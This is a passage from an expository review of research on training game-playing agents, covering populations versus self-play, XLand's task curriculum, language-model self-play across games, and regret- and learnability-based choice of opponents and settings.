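The first experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, using 1,000 search steps per warrior. On average, an evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors. For 283 of the human warriors (96.3%), at least one warrior in the evolved set won or tied. The 96.3% figure is not evidence of how the set would perform against unfamiliar opponents, because every human warrior had been the training target for one member of the set. Using the set in a match would also require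 knowing which member to choose.

In the main experiment, the target changed every round because each new warrior had to defeat the champions of previous rounds in a single battle. Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times from different human-written starting warriors, and varied how many past champions each new warrior faced. They then tested champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors, and defined a champion's generality as the share it defeated or tied.

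Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the better warriors defeated or tied 84.5% of the human programs. Generality also rose in runs where each warrior trained only against the latest champion, so a changing opponent was useful even without a long history. Increasing the history from one champion to ten reduced the number of three-warrior cycles by 77%. Part of that reduction may come from champions becoming more alike, since results among similar agents tend to look transitive.

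Champions from separate runs also grew more alike in their results against the human warriors, although their code remained as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to different species evolving eyes independently. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. If it continued at the fitted rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The trend suggests that Core War has a generally useful style of play that runs move towards from many starting points. But a shared style could mean shared weaknesses, and none of the 317 human warriors was written to beat a particular champion.

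### Keeping an archive in a pursuit game

If the benefit of a population comes from variety, a search that deliberately preserves variety should produce stronger policies. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tested this in *Foundation Model Self-Play* with Car Tag, a game where a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle has 1,000 time steps to catch a slower evader that can turn freely. The language model GPT-4o wrote the policies for both sides as code, up to 250 per side.

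The quality-diversity variant keeps an archive of policies for each side. A language model receives some existing policies and a match result, then writes a policy meant to be different. A second model turns the new policy's code into 64 numbers, which the algorithm uses to find the most similar policies in the archive. The language model then judges whether the new policy is novel. If so, it joins the archive; otherwise it competes with its nearest neighbour and only the better one stays. A weak but unusual policy can therefore survive and later help the language model write a strong one.

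The archive came to include techniques from several parts of computer science, such as tree search for planning ahead and statistical filters for predicting the opponent's position. In a tournament between each method's best policies and a few human designs, the archive's best pursuer equalled or beat two human-designed pursuers, and its best evader matched a strong human-designed evader.

Much of this success did not depend on the archive. A simpler variant that kept only one policy per side produced the highest-rated evader. A baseline that asked the model for new policies without telling it any results also produced pursuers better than the same two human designs. Dharna and colleagues found that the differences in strength were not statistically significant, and suggested that the model already knew many good control methods from its training data. The archive variant did score highest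 on a combined measure of quality and variety, so its clearest advantage was finding many competent strategies.

### The comparison with well-tuned self-play

Unlike these experiments, Rudolph and colleagues' 7,000 runs compare a population with the strongest form of self-play on exact exploitability. Four of their five games are played on 3×3 boards, with each player's moves hidden from the other. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players try to complete a line. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Both games have a standard version, in which a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again, and an "abrupt" version, in which that player loses the turn. The fifth game is Liar's Dice, where players roll dice in secret and bid on how many of all the dice show a particular face.

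These games have between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations as the players see them. Leduc poker, used to test many earlier algorithms, has 936. The comparison covered seven algorithms, including NFSP, PSRO and three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action according to how well it turned out. Each algorithm had three runs with each of 50 combinations of settings per game. The five best combinations then had ten new runs each.

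The policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and matched or beat the others in direct play. NFSP came close in a few cases. PSRO did badly in three of the games and only occasionally found an equilibrium in a fourth, standard Dark Hex.

Inexact learning cannot be the whole explanation. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exactly computed best responses on the four board games. After 512 iterations it had solved standard Dark Hex, but its exploitability in the other three games was still between 0.10 and 0.29. The best exact method in each of those games had an exploitability below 0.001. In deep reinforcement learning, each of these iterations would be a whole training run.

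Magnetic mirror descent, one of the successful self-play methods, picks as its next policy the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,D(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)/\eta$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $\pi_t$ is the current policy, and $D$ measures how far apart two policies are. The $\alpha$ term pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, which helps to stop self-play from cycling, and the last term limits the size of each update. Other policy-gradient methods get a similar effect from a bonus for unpredictable play. The best bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Researchers who kept the default would have seen self-play do badly and might have blamed the lack of a population.

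The comparison is limited because four of the games are similar and the study tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. Training stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling for every algorithm. Rudolph and colleagues do not regard their hypothesis as established.

### How far do the results conflict?

These results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Core War generality and Car Tag ratings measure average performance against opponents that did not train to beat the finished policy, whereas exploitability measures worst-case performance. In Leduc poker, PSRO won more from the fixed programs but was still easier to exploit. Training against a changing set of opponents could therefore make Core War programs more general even if it did little to reduce exploitability in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

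The need for randomness probably explains much of PSRO's difficulty. In a match of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a single network that picks each move at random is unexploitable. PSRO randomises only once, when it picks a policy for the whole match. If all its policies are deterministic, it needs at least $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ of them to be equally unpredictable in every round. In the 7,000-run study, PSRO's new policies came from DQN, which learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value. PSRO sometimes succeeded in only one game, standard Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. In Core War, being predictable doesn't hurt a warrior when its test opponents are fixed programs.

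Randomness also makes self-play harder, but better learning methods can reduce the difficulty. When a good policy must mix its actions, the score after any one decision depends heavily on which later actions were sampled. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) replaces those chance outcomes with averages over all the actions the policy might have taken. This cut exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned policy-gradient methods, without a population of past opponents.

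Regularisation towards uniform play keeps pulling an agent towards bad actions, and this matters more in large games. *EMAgnet* (2026) tested three small games modified to add an option to forfeit at every decision. Regularising towards uniform play keeps pulling the agent towards forfeiting, however obviously bad that is. If the agent is instead regularised towards a moving average of its network's past weights, the pull towards forfeiting fades as it learns to avoid that option. This method gave the lowest exploitability in all three games. Loosely speaking, the average partly serves the purpose of a population, because it uses the agent's past to limit how its play changes, without storing past opponents.

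StarCraft II has far more bad actions than good ones, so regularising towards uniformly random play would work poorly. AlphaStar's training instead penalised departures from the network trained to imitate human players. This regularisation may be why its self-play reached almost the same Elo as training that mixed in past opponents. That agrees with the results of Rudolph and colleagues. The large additional gain from exploiters is harder to reconcile with those results, because the main agents in that league were already regularised this way.

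It is still unclear whether well-tuned self-play could match a league in a game of that size. Fan and Farina showed that self-play with a single policy scales to large card games. Their agent beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player game, with the same training budget, and it won on average against Slumbot, a strong poker program. But a win over one fixed program doesn't show how much a newly trained adversary could win from the agent, and exact exploitability can't feasibly be computed in these games. For very large games, AlphaStar's comparison of leagues remains the more direct evidence about counter-strategies. It supports adding opponents that search for weaknesses over adding more past opponents, though the exploiters may also have brought more computation.

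## What does training across many games and worlds add?

A league such as AlphaStar's varies an agent's opponents but keeps the game the same. XLand, the simulated world DeepMind presented in July 2021, also varies the map and the players' goals. An agent in XLand must read its goal, and its tests include goals it never pursued in training.

### What an XLand task contains

Stooke and colleagues define a task as a world, a goal for each player, and a policy for each co-player:

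$$x = (w,\ (g_1,\dots,g_n),\ (\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n))$$

The agent in training is player 1, so the list of policies starts at $\pi_2$. The world $w$ sets the starting conditions, including the layout of floors and ramps and the positions of players and objects. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries a gadget that can freeze an object for five seconds, or remove an object or another player from the world for three seconds. The agent receives a first-person image, a signal for whether it is holding something, and its own goal. It does not see its co-players' goals or its own reward.

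Goals are logical combinations of simple relations, such as holding an object, being near it, seeing it, or having it on a certain floor. A goal can offer several options, each satisfied when all its relations are true. For example, a player might have to "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". The player scores one point for every time step in which at least one option is satisfied. An episode has 900 steps, about two minutes of play, so no score can exceed 900.

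Hide and seek needs only one relation for each player:

$$g_{\text{seek}} = \text{see(me, opponent)}, \qquad g_{\text{hide}} = \text{not(see(opponent, me))}$$

Exactly one of the two players scores at any moment, so the game is fully competitive. If both players instead want a yellow pyramid near a yellow sphere, they always score together and the game is fully cooperative. Stooke and colleagues take every combination of true and false relations in which somebody scores, and measure competitiveness as the fraction in which some players score and others do not. If one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid, somebody scores in three of the four combinations and only one player scores in two of those three, so competitiveness is 2/3. Both players can still succeed at once, so a game can rate as fairly competitive based on the logic of its goals even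 when there is little conflict between the players.

A 9-by-9 grid allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts, and goals with three options of three relations each give more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. These counts overstate the variety in one respect, because new games recombine the same 200 or so relations and keep the same controls and physics.

### How the training tasks keep changing

Most tasks drawn at random from so large a space would be too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training process therefore tries out each candidate task first, with ten episodes played by the current agent and ten by a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if three conditions hold:

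1. The agent rarely gets a high score. With one possible setting, a single score above 450 in the ten episodes rules the task out as already solved.
2. The agent reliably beats the random policy, for example by at least 2 points in all ten episodes. This excludes tasks that are still out of reach.
3. The random policy does badly, for example averaging below 5 points, because a task that random movement can solve has little to teach.

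A task on which the agent scores between 100 and 200 while the random policy scores 0 would pass. A task on which the agent always scores 0 would fail, but it could pass months of simulated play later, once the agent had improved. (Later methods often select tasks by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one.)

The thresholds in these conditions also change, through population-based training. Several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. From time to time the process compares two of them, and if one is clearly better, it replaces the worse one with a copy of the better one, with slightly altered settings. Settings that produce good agents therefore spread, and nobody has to decide in advance how hard the tasks should be at each stage.

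Stooke and colleagues ran this whole procedure five times in sequence. Each new generation began with fresh networks that first learned to imitate the previous generation's best agent (distillation) while also learning from reward. That agent also joined the pool of co-players, which started with one policy that stood still and one that acted at random. The fifth generation therefore trained with only six co-players, four of them the best agents of earlier generations. A co-player's behaviour changes with the goal it receives, so the pool is more varied than its size suggests, but XLand's games and worlds vary far more than its co-players do.

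The first two generations had a different reward. An untrained agent seldom stumbles on a state that satisfies its goal, and once it is in one, any further movement risks losing the points. Stooke and colleagues therefore paid these agents for changing the state of the goal:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the goal is satisfied at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the goal is to hold a purple sphere, the agent earns a point each time it picks the sphere up or puts it down. This reward pushes the agent to explore but doesn't teach it to keep a goal satisfied. From the third generation on, the agents received the ordinary reward.

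### Comparing a specialist with a generalist

A score of 300 can be excellent on one task and poor on another. To make scores comparable, Stooke and colleagues divide an agent's result by the best result that a known set of policies can guarantee:

$$\text{normalised score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\min_{c} R(\pi, g, c)}{\max_{\pi'} \min_{c} R(\pi', g, c)}$$

$R$ is the average score of a policy with goal $g$, and $c$ is the choice of co-players and their goals. Both the maximum and the minimum are taken over mixtures of the known policies, so the denominator is the value of a Nash equilibrium among those policies.

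They then compare agents at every percentile up to the median. Suppose a specialist scores 1 on two of five games and 0 on the other three, while a generalist scores 0.3 on all five.

| Agent | Worst | Second worst | Median | Second best | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Generalist | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The specialist has the higher average, but the generalist scores higher at every percentile up to the median, so it Pareto-dominates the specialist over that range. If the comparison covered all five columns, neither agent would dominate. Stopping at the median is a deliberate choice in favour of breadth, because high scores on an agent's better half of games cannot make up for failures on the rest. But if the specialist mastered just one more game, for a total of three, its median would jump from 0 to 1, and neither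 agent would dominate the other.

### What the agents achieved

DeepMind reports that each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of a world and a game with each of seven co-players. The test games and worlds were held out from training, as were five of the seven co-players.

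| Measure on the test tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised scores | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The tasks on which the agent never scored were impossible. Nearly all required it to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a bug had put the target object out of reach. The larger change was in the 10th-percentile score. The early agents could reach most goals briefly, while the final ones could also keep them satisfied.

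A score of 112% is possible because the test scores are relative to a fixed set of older policies that doesn't include the new agent. If the best mixture of the old policies satisfies a goal for 300 steps and the new agent satisfies it for 336, the new agent scores 112%. The median therefore shows that the agent usually outperformed its predecessors, but not how close it came to the best possible play. All relative measures have this limitation.

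Stooke and colleagues also tested the agent on hand-designed tasks, including hide and seek. They took 13 versions of the agent from different points in the last generation's training and matched every pair in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although none had trained on hide and seek or against any of the others. Their skills did transfer, but to a task fairly similar to some they had trained on, in which the agent had to see another player who was pursuing some other goal.

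Some of the new behaviour appeared in games where the players' interests only partly conflict. In a version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself as training went on. It was more likely to dominate very early versions of itself, perhaps because they weren't skilled enough to cooperate with.

The broad training also made new tasks quicker to learn. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, the agent began with 39% of the 900-point maximum. After 100 million more steps on each task, about 30 minutes of training, it reached 77%. New agents trained for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and scored nothing on most tasks. But the experienced agent had already trained for 2,000 times as long, so some advantage is unsurprising. An agent trained for 200 billion steps on a handful of games would have been a better control for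 testing the value of breadth.

### Was it the breadth or the curriculum?

Stooke and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them, in runs of 20 billion steps that resembled the third generation. They measured the 10th percentile of normalised scores:

- Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%. The original had a component that estimated the value of each option in a goal and directed attention to the best one.
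- Removing the task filter, with other things held constant, lowered the score by about 65%.

In a separate test of early training, the full method scored on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without the filter and the reward for changing the goal's state, the agent learned nothing useful.

An agent trained without the filter still had the whole space of worlds and games to train on, but it scored poorly. So breadth alone helped little at this training budget, and much of the improvement came from the curriculum, the choice of which tasks to present and when. From the third generation on, the accepted tasks had stronger co-players, more competitive games and fewer options per goal, although nobody had programmed this change.

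The experiment doesn't show the reverse, that a good curriculum would have been enough without the breadth. None of the ablations keeps the filter, restricts training to a few hundred games, and tests the agent on the same held-out tasks. The 65% figure may also depend on the length of training. An unfiltered agent spends much of its time on tasks it learns nothing from, so if it had trained for ten times as many steps, as the final agents did, it might have caught up somewhat or fallen further behind.

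Stooke and colleagues let the fourth generation of agents keep training alongside the fifth, and the fifth overtook it with the same amount of further training. The fifth had both a teacher to imitate and one more co-player, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the fresh start and how much from the new opponent.

### Where the XLand agent fell short

One game possible in XLand is a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, in which purple beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black. A player scores while holding a sphere, unless the opponent holds one of the same colour or of the colour that beats it. Stooke and colleagues gave the co-player only the goal of holding the yellow sphere, so the winning counter was to pick up the purple one. Neither of the two agents they tested sought it out. The fourth-generation agent tended to take a sphere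 at random and scored nothing when that sphere was black. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere from the co-player and kept it away.

The later agent solved the problem in a narrow sense, earning reward by stealing because it was better at grabbing and holding objects. Against a rival with equal physical skill, an agent would need to notice which sphere the rival preferred and choose accordingly. The later agent showed no sign of doing this, even against a co-player that never changed its choice.

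In another hand-designed task, the agent had to bring a co-player onto a certain floor. The co-player was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk there. It failed because it never experimented with the co-player's behaviour, although it did experiment with objects, moving three cubes around until it solved a puzzle. After half an hour of fine-tuning, it could solve an easy version of the task. The agent also handled a change of goal halfway through an episode almost as well as a fixed goal, but in that test it was told the new goal and its co-player stood still. Adapting to another player is harder. DeepMind later trained a different XLand agent to learn within an episode.

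Other failures came from gaps in training. None of the training worlds had a chasm without an exit, and when the agent met one in testing, it fell in and got stuck. No training world required building a ramp to reach a higher floor either. The agent could sometimes build one, but it failed when it needed several.

The opponents in the test set were also fairly weak. One of the seven co-players did nothing and another moved at random, and together these two account for 3,356 of the 11,746 tasks. The other five were agents from earlier in the project, trained on simpler tasks. Stooke and colleagues' agent had its highest normalised scores in the most competitive games. This could mean that the training was especially good for competition, or that the older agents were especially bad at it and so set a low standard.

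No one trained an adversary against the finished agent. The normalised score includes a worst case, but only over co-players already in the set, none of which had learned to exploit this agent. The results are good evidence that the agent is robust on average to new combinations of XLand's parts when its opponents are modestly skilled, but worst-case robustness remains untested.

### Language models that play several games

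In XLand, an agent's goals had to be written in a logical notation. A language model can read the rules of any game in plain text, which makes it easier to train one model on games that have little in common. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, through self-play, with the model playing both sides. The games were Tic-Tac-Toe, the three-card game Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. Because moving first can be an advantage, they compared each result with the average for the same game and turn order. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning before its moves.

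Liu and colleagues compared the three-game model with specialists that had spent the same 400 training steps on one game each. The opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model from Google. The unseen games were Snake, a dice game called Pig, and Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other. These are the win rates:

| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Average of three unseen games | Average of all six |
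|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe specialist | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% | 68.5% | 52.9% |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% | 69.4% | 52.7% |
| Negotiation specialist | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% | 69.3% | 48.6% |
| Three-game model | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 71.8% | 59.5% |

The three-game model had the best overall average, but the comparison favoured it because it had practised all three training games and each specialist had practised only one. On the unseen games, it led the best specialist by just 2.4 percentage points. It did worse than the specialists at Tic-Tac-Toe and negotiation, but better than the Kuhn poker specialist at Kuhn poker.

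Training on any one of the games produces most of the improvement on the unseen ones. Part of that improvement may have little to do with strategy. The original model did worse than random play at Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn poker, which suggests that it often failed to produce a sensible move. An ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% over the six games, close to the three-game model's result.

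Testing against a single opponent can also hide large differences in skill between agents. The negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its Pig games against Gemini, and the other specialists did about as well. But when the specialists played Pig against one another, the negotiation specialist won only 1.1% of its games, while the poker specialist won 91.7%.

In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) kept the same three games but had another language model, GPT-4, grade the player's reasoning. A win counted for more if the reasoning behind it was abstract enough to apply elsewhere, such as working out an expected value. Their model beat Liu and colleagues' method on all three unseen games. In Pig, for example, it won 96% of its games, compared with 76% for Liu and colleagues' method. However, they report only ten matches per game, which is very few and cannot by itself produce a figure of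 96%. In Liu and colleagues' own test, their model had won 99.8% of its Pig games against the same Gemini model. With results this unstable, the comparison is weak evidence of which method generalises better.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger opponents and more matches. The researchers trained a generalist on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, then tested it over 1,000 games on a harder relative of each: Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger Hanabi. Its opponents in the competitive games were tree-search programs or players following a Nash equilibrium. The generalist improved by 28.7% at Leduc poker and 22.9% at the larger Hanabi. Specialists' skills also transferred to the harder version of their own game, but the generalist did well across the whole set of games.

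Good results against an equilibrium player don't imply low exploitability, because such a player doesn't try to exploit weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move equally often at random only ties on average with "always rock", which is easy to exploit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey of self-improving agents, warns that self-play can create brittle competence, and none of these game tests included training a new opponent to look for such brittleness.

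### Do more games help a model reason?

Most of this research aims to use competition to teach a model to reason rather than to win games, and it tests the model on mathematics and science questions. Success on these questions is a form of transfer and is relevant to how broadly the model has learned, but it is not evidence that the model is harder to beat.

In Liu and colleagues' study, training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average over eight such tests from 34.0% to 43.4%, and training on all three games raised it to 44.5%. Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, was thus enough to produce about nine tenths of the gain from all three. The model seems to have learned habits that help in both the games and the tests, such as going through a problem case by case, which it did in 72% of its late game transcripts and 71% of its mathematics solutions.

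Feng and colleagues found a slightly larger benefit from variety. Their three-game model had or tied for the highest score on six of nine tests. It averaged 47.2% across all nine, compared with 45.9% for the Kuhn poker specialist. More than half of that difference comes from one 30-question mathematics contest, where the three-game model answered the equivalent of two more questions correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' study, by contrast, the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist averaged 63.5% on reasoning tests and the generalist 62.8% when each model worked alone, both up from 60.7%.

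With only three games, then, training on several has a small and inconsistent advantage over training on one. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range. They had a language model write new two-player zero-sum games by filling in the rules inside a fixed program, which handled rewards and hidden information so that the generated code couldn't corrupt them. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different outcomes. Including the three original games, this gave 29 families and 336 variants.

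Their cleanest test of breadth varied the number of game families while holding the number of recorded games constant. A larger model played the games against itself, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate it. The smaller model's average score on 13 reasoning tests was 59.1% with 4 families and 63.5% with 23. Recording more matches from the same families helped much less. With all 29 families, the average hardly rose after the first 1,000 or so records. XLand lacked this comparison, although here the model learned by imitation rather than self-play and was tested on exam questions rather than against opponents.

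The variety need not come from games. When Li and colleagues had the same teacher solve ordinary logic and mathematics problems, with the same amount of text, the small model averaged 60.8%, compared with 62.5% for the synthesised games and 60.6% for the three original games. The games did better on three of the four models tested, but on the fourth, Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems did better by 5.8 points.

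Self-play on so many games ran into a difficulty much like the one that XLand's filter addressed. A training run visits most variants only a few times, so it has no reliable average against which to judge a result. Li and colleagues' solution combines the other recent results from the same game with a prediction based on similar games:

$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $K$ other results, $m$ is the prediction, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight the prediction gets. They used $\kappa = 4$ and played each variant five times per update. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the expected result $b$ is 0.3, and a win, worth 1, counts as 0.7 better than expected. (A further term adjusts for the position on the board.)

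Self-play with this estimate raised the small model's average from 62.5% to 64.9%. Self-play on the same games with Liu and colleagues' method, which keeps a separate running average for each variant, raised it only to 62.7%. For two of the other three models, self-play with the older method slightly lowered the average.

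## How should training choose the next opponent and setting?

XLand's task filter used thresholds for what counted as too easy or too hard. Another approach scores each candidate task and trains the agent on the highest-scoring ones. In a competitive game, a task combines an opponent with a setting, such as a map or a race track, so the score has to account for both.

### Difficulty and regret

The simplest approach is to score tasks by difficulty and train on whatever the agent does worst at, but this favors impossible tasks, which teach the agent nothing. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had a language model write both settings and policies as code, and they chose each new setting by finding the candidate on which the current mixture of policies did worst. They needed hand-written checks to reject mazes that no policy could solve, and they suggest using regret to avoid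 such settings in future.

Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a task and the best score possible there. For an agent with policy $\pi$, in setting $\theta$ and against opponent $\pi'$, it is

$$\text{Regret}(\theta,\pi') = \max_{\pi^*} V^\theta(\pi^*,\pi') - V^\theta(\pi,\pi')$$

where $V^\theta$ is the average score in that setting. On an impossible task regret is zero, because the best possible score is as low as the agent's. It is also zero on a task the agent has mastered. Among the tasks in between, regret favours the simplest ones the agent cannot yet solve, as *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) notes. Scores usually shrink with the time taken, so if the agent scores nothing in two settings, the one with the quicker solution has the higher regret.

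There is also a theoretical argument for regret. Suppose a teacher picks each task and earns the agent's regret as its payoff, while the agent tries to keep that payoff low. At a Nash equilibrium of this zero-sum game, the agent's policy makes its largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta,\,\pi'}\ \text{Regret}(\theta,\pi')$$

At equilibrium, the agent falls short of the best possible score by at most an amount called the minimax regret, on any task the teacher could have picked. The argument does not show that training will reach this equilibrium.

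### Estimating regret when the best score is unknown

On most tasks nobody knows the best possible score, so training has to use an estimate. There are three common ones:

- **A second agent.** PAIRED, which *PACE* (2026) describes as the first principled method of this kind, trains another agent alongside the main one and subtracts the main agent's score from the other's. If the task is impossible, both fail and the estimate is zero. It is also zero if the task is possible but neither agent has learned to do it.
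- **Maximum Monte Carlo.** This compares the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the task, $R_{\max}$, with the score its network predicts at each step, $V(s_t)$. The estimate is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (R_{\max} - V(s_t))$. If the agent once scored 1 and now predicts 0.4 on average, the estimate is 0.6.
- **Positive value loss.** This averages how much better play turned out than the network predicted, and counts any disappointment as zero.

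Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) uses such estimates to build a curriculum. It generates settings at random, keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer, and trains the agent on settings drawn from the buffer.

### Why opponent and setting must be chosen together

An opponent's strengths can depend on the map. Open ground may be hardest against a player who attacks head-on, and winding corridors against one who defends. Suppose an agent has these regrets:

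| | Opponent A | Opponent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Setting 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.75 | |

A teacher that picks the setting with the highest average regret chooses setting 1, and one that picks the opponent with the highest average regret chooses B. Together they have the agent train against B in setting 1, where its regret is 0.6. The agent doesn't practise its worst weakness, a regret of 0.9 against B in setting 2, because setting 2 has a lower average regret.

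In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) estimated one trained agent's regret in 16 random settings against each of its training opponents, in each of two games. In both games, choosing the setting and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, missed the pair with the highest regret.

### How MAESTRO works

MAESTRO, which is also a chapter of Samvelyan's thesis, keeps a population of frozen past copies of the agent. Each copy has its own buffer of up to 1,000 settings in which the agent's estimated regret against that copy is high. Training repeats these steps:

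1. Pick an opponent from the population, usually the one whose buffer contains the highest regret.
2. With probability 1/2, draw a setting from that opponent's buffer, play a match there, and update the agent.
3. Otherwise, generate a random setting and play a match there without updating the agent.
4. After either kind of match, estimate the regret and update that opponent's buffer.
5. From time to time, add a frozen copy of the current agent to the population, with an empty buffer.

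With $N$ opponents, training picks the one with the highest regret with probability $(N-\lambda(N-1))/N$ and each of the others with probability $\lambda/N$. Samvelyan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so with ten opponents the top one is picked 91% of the time and the others 1% each. Playing the others occasionally helps the agent retain its skill against them.

The opponents are frozen because a regret estimate applies only to the opponent it was measured against. In self-play the opponent changes with every update, so a buffer would soon fill with outdated estimates.

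### MAESTRO's results

Samvelyan and colleagues used two games. LaserTag is a version of the tagging game from the early PSRO experiments, played on grids of random size with random walls, where the first player to tag the other wins. In MultiCarRacing, two cars drive a lap of a random track, and the first car to reach each piece of the track earns more reward for it.

The six baselines combined two ways of choosing settings (at random or with PLR) with three ways of choosing opponents (self-play, an even mixture of past copies, or AlphaStar's weighting towards harder opponents). All the agents then played one another on 13 LaserTag maps and 21 Formula 1 tracks, all designed by people and held out from training. MAESTRO had the highest average score in both games. The self-play baselines had led early in LaserTag, partly because they updated their agents more often.

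MAESTRO also beat specialists on four LaserTag maps and three tracks that it had not trained on. Each specialist had trained only on the map or track where it was tested, for the same number of updates. This supports training on many settings rather than one, although MAESTRO also chose opponents by regret.

In an ablation, MAESTRO learned faster and became more robust than versions that chose opponents at random or by AlphaStar's weighting. All three kept a separate buffer for each opponent, so the difference came only from how opponents were chosen.

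These results are evidence of average-case robustness. The test opponents were unfamiliar, but none had trained against the finished agent.

Samvelyan and colleagues offer a proof about worst-case robustness in two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything. They conclude that, at equilibrium, MAESTRO's agent plays a Nash equilibrium in every setting that the curriculum still selects. However, the proof assumes that each selected opponent is a best response to the agent, and choosing opponents by regret does not ensure this.

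Suppose an agent can play safe, which always scores 0, or gamble, which wins 10 points from a careless opponent and loses 1 to a careful one. Always playing safe is unexploitable, but it has a regret of 10 against the careless opponent. The minimax-regret policy gambles ten times out of eleven and has a regret of about 0.91 against either opponent. The careful opponent then wins an average of 0.91 points a round. Minimising regret can therefore make an agent easier to exploit, because regret also counts missed chances to beat weak players.

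### Selecting by learnability instead

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual estimates find useful settings. They took 2,500 settings from the robot navigation simulator JaxNav, spread evenly from ones the agent never solved to ones it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo tended to be slightly higher in settings the agent solved more often. Positive value loss was somewhat better at finding half-learned settings, but it was so noisy that it was also high in many solved ones.

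They suspect that the robot's limited view makes its network bad at predicting scores. If an agent always scores 1 in a setting but predicts 0.7, Maximum Monte Carlo estimates a regret of 0.3, although the true regret is 0. If the agent has never solved a setting that can be solved, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the estimate is close to zero, although the true regret is 1.

Their alternative for win-or-lose tasks is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The factor $p$ is the chance of a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. Here is how the three scores compare:

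| Task | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate | Difficulty (failure rate) | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible but never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calling a fair coin before it is tossed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The main weakness of learnability, shown in the last row, is that it counts pure chance as something to learn. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit it to deterministic tasks. This is a serious restriction in competitive games because a good opponent may play at random. Two perfect players of a fair game with no ties each win half the time, so the learnability score stays at its maximum however long they practise.

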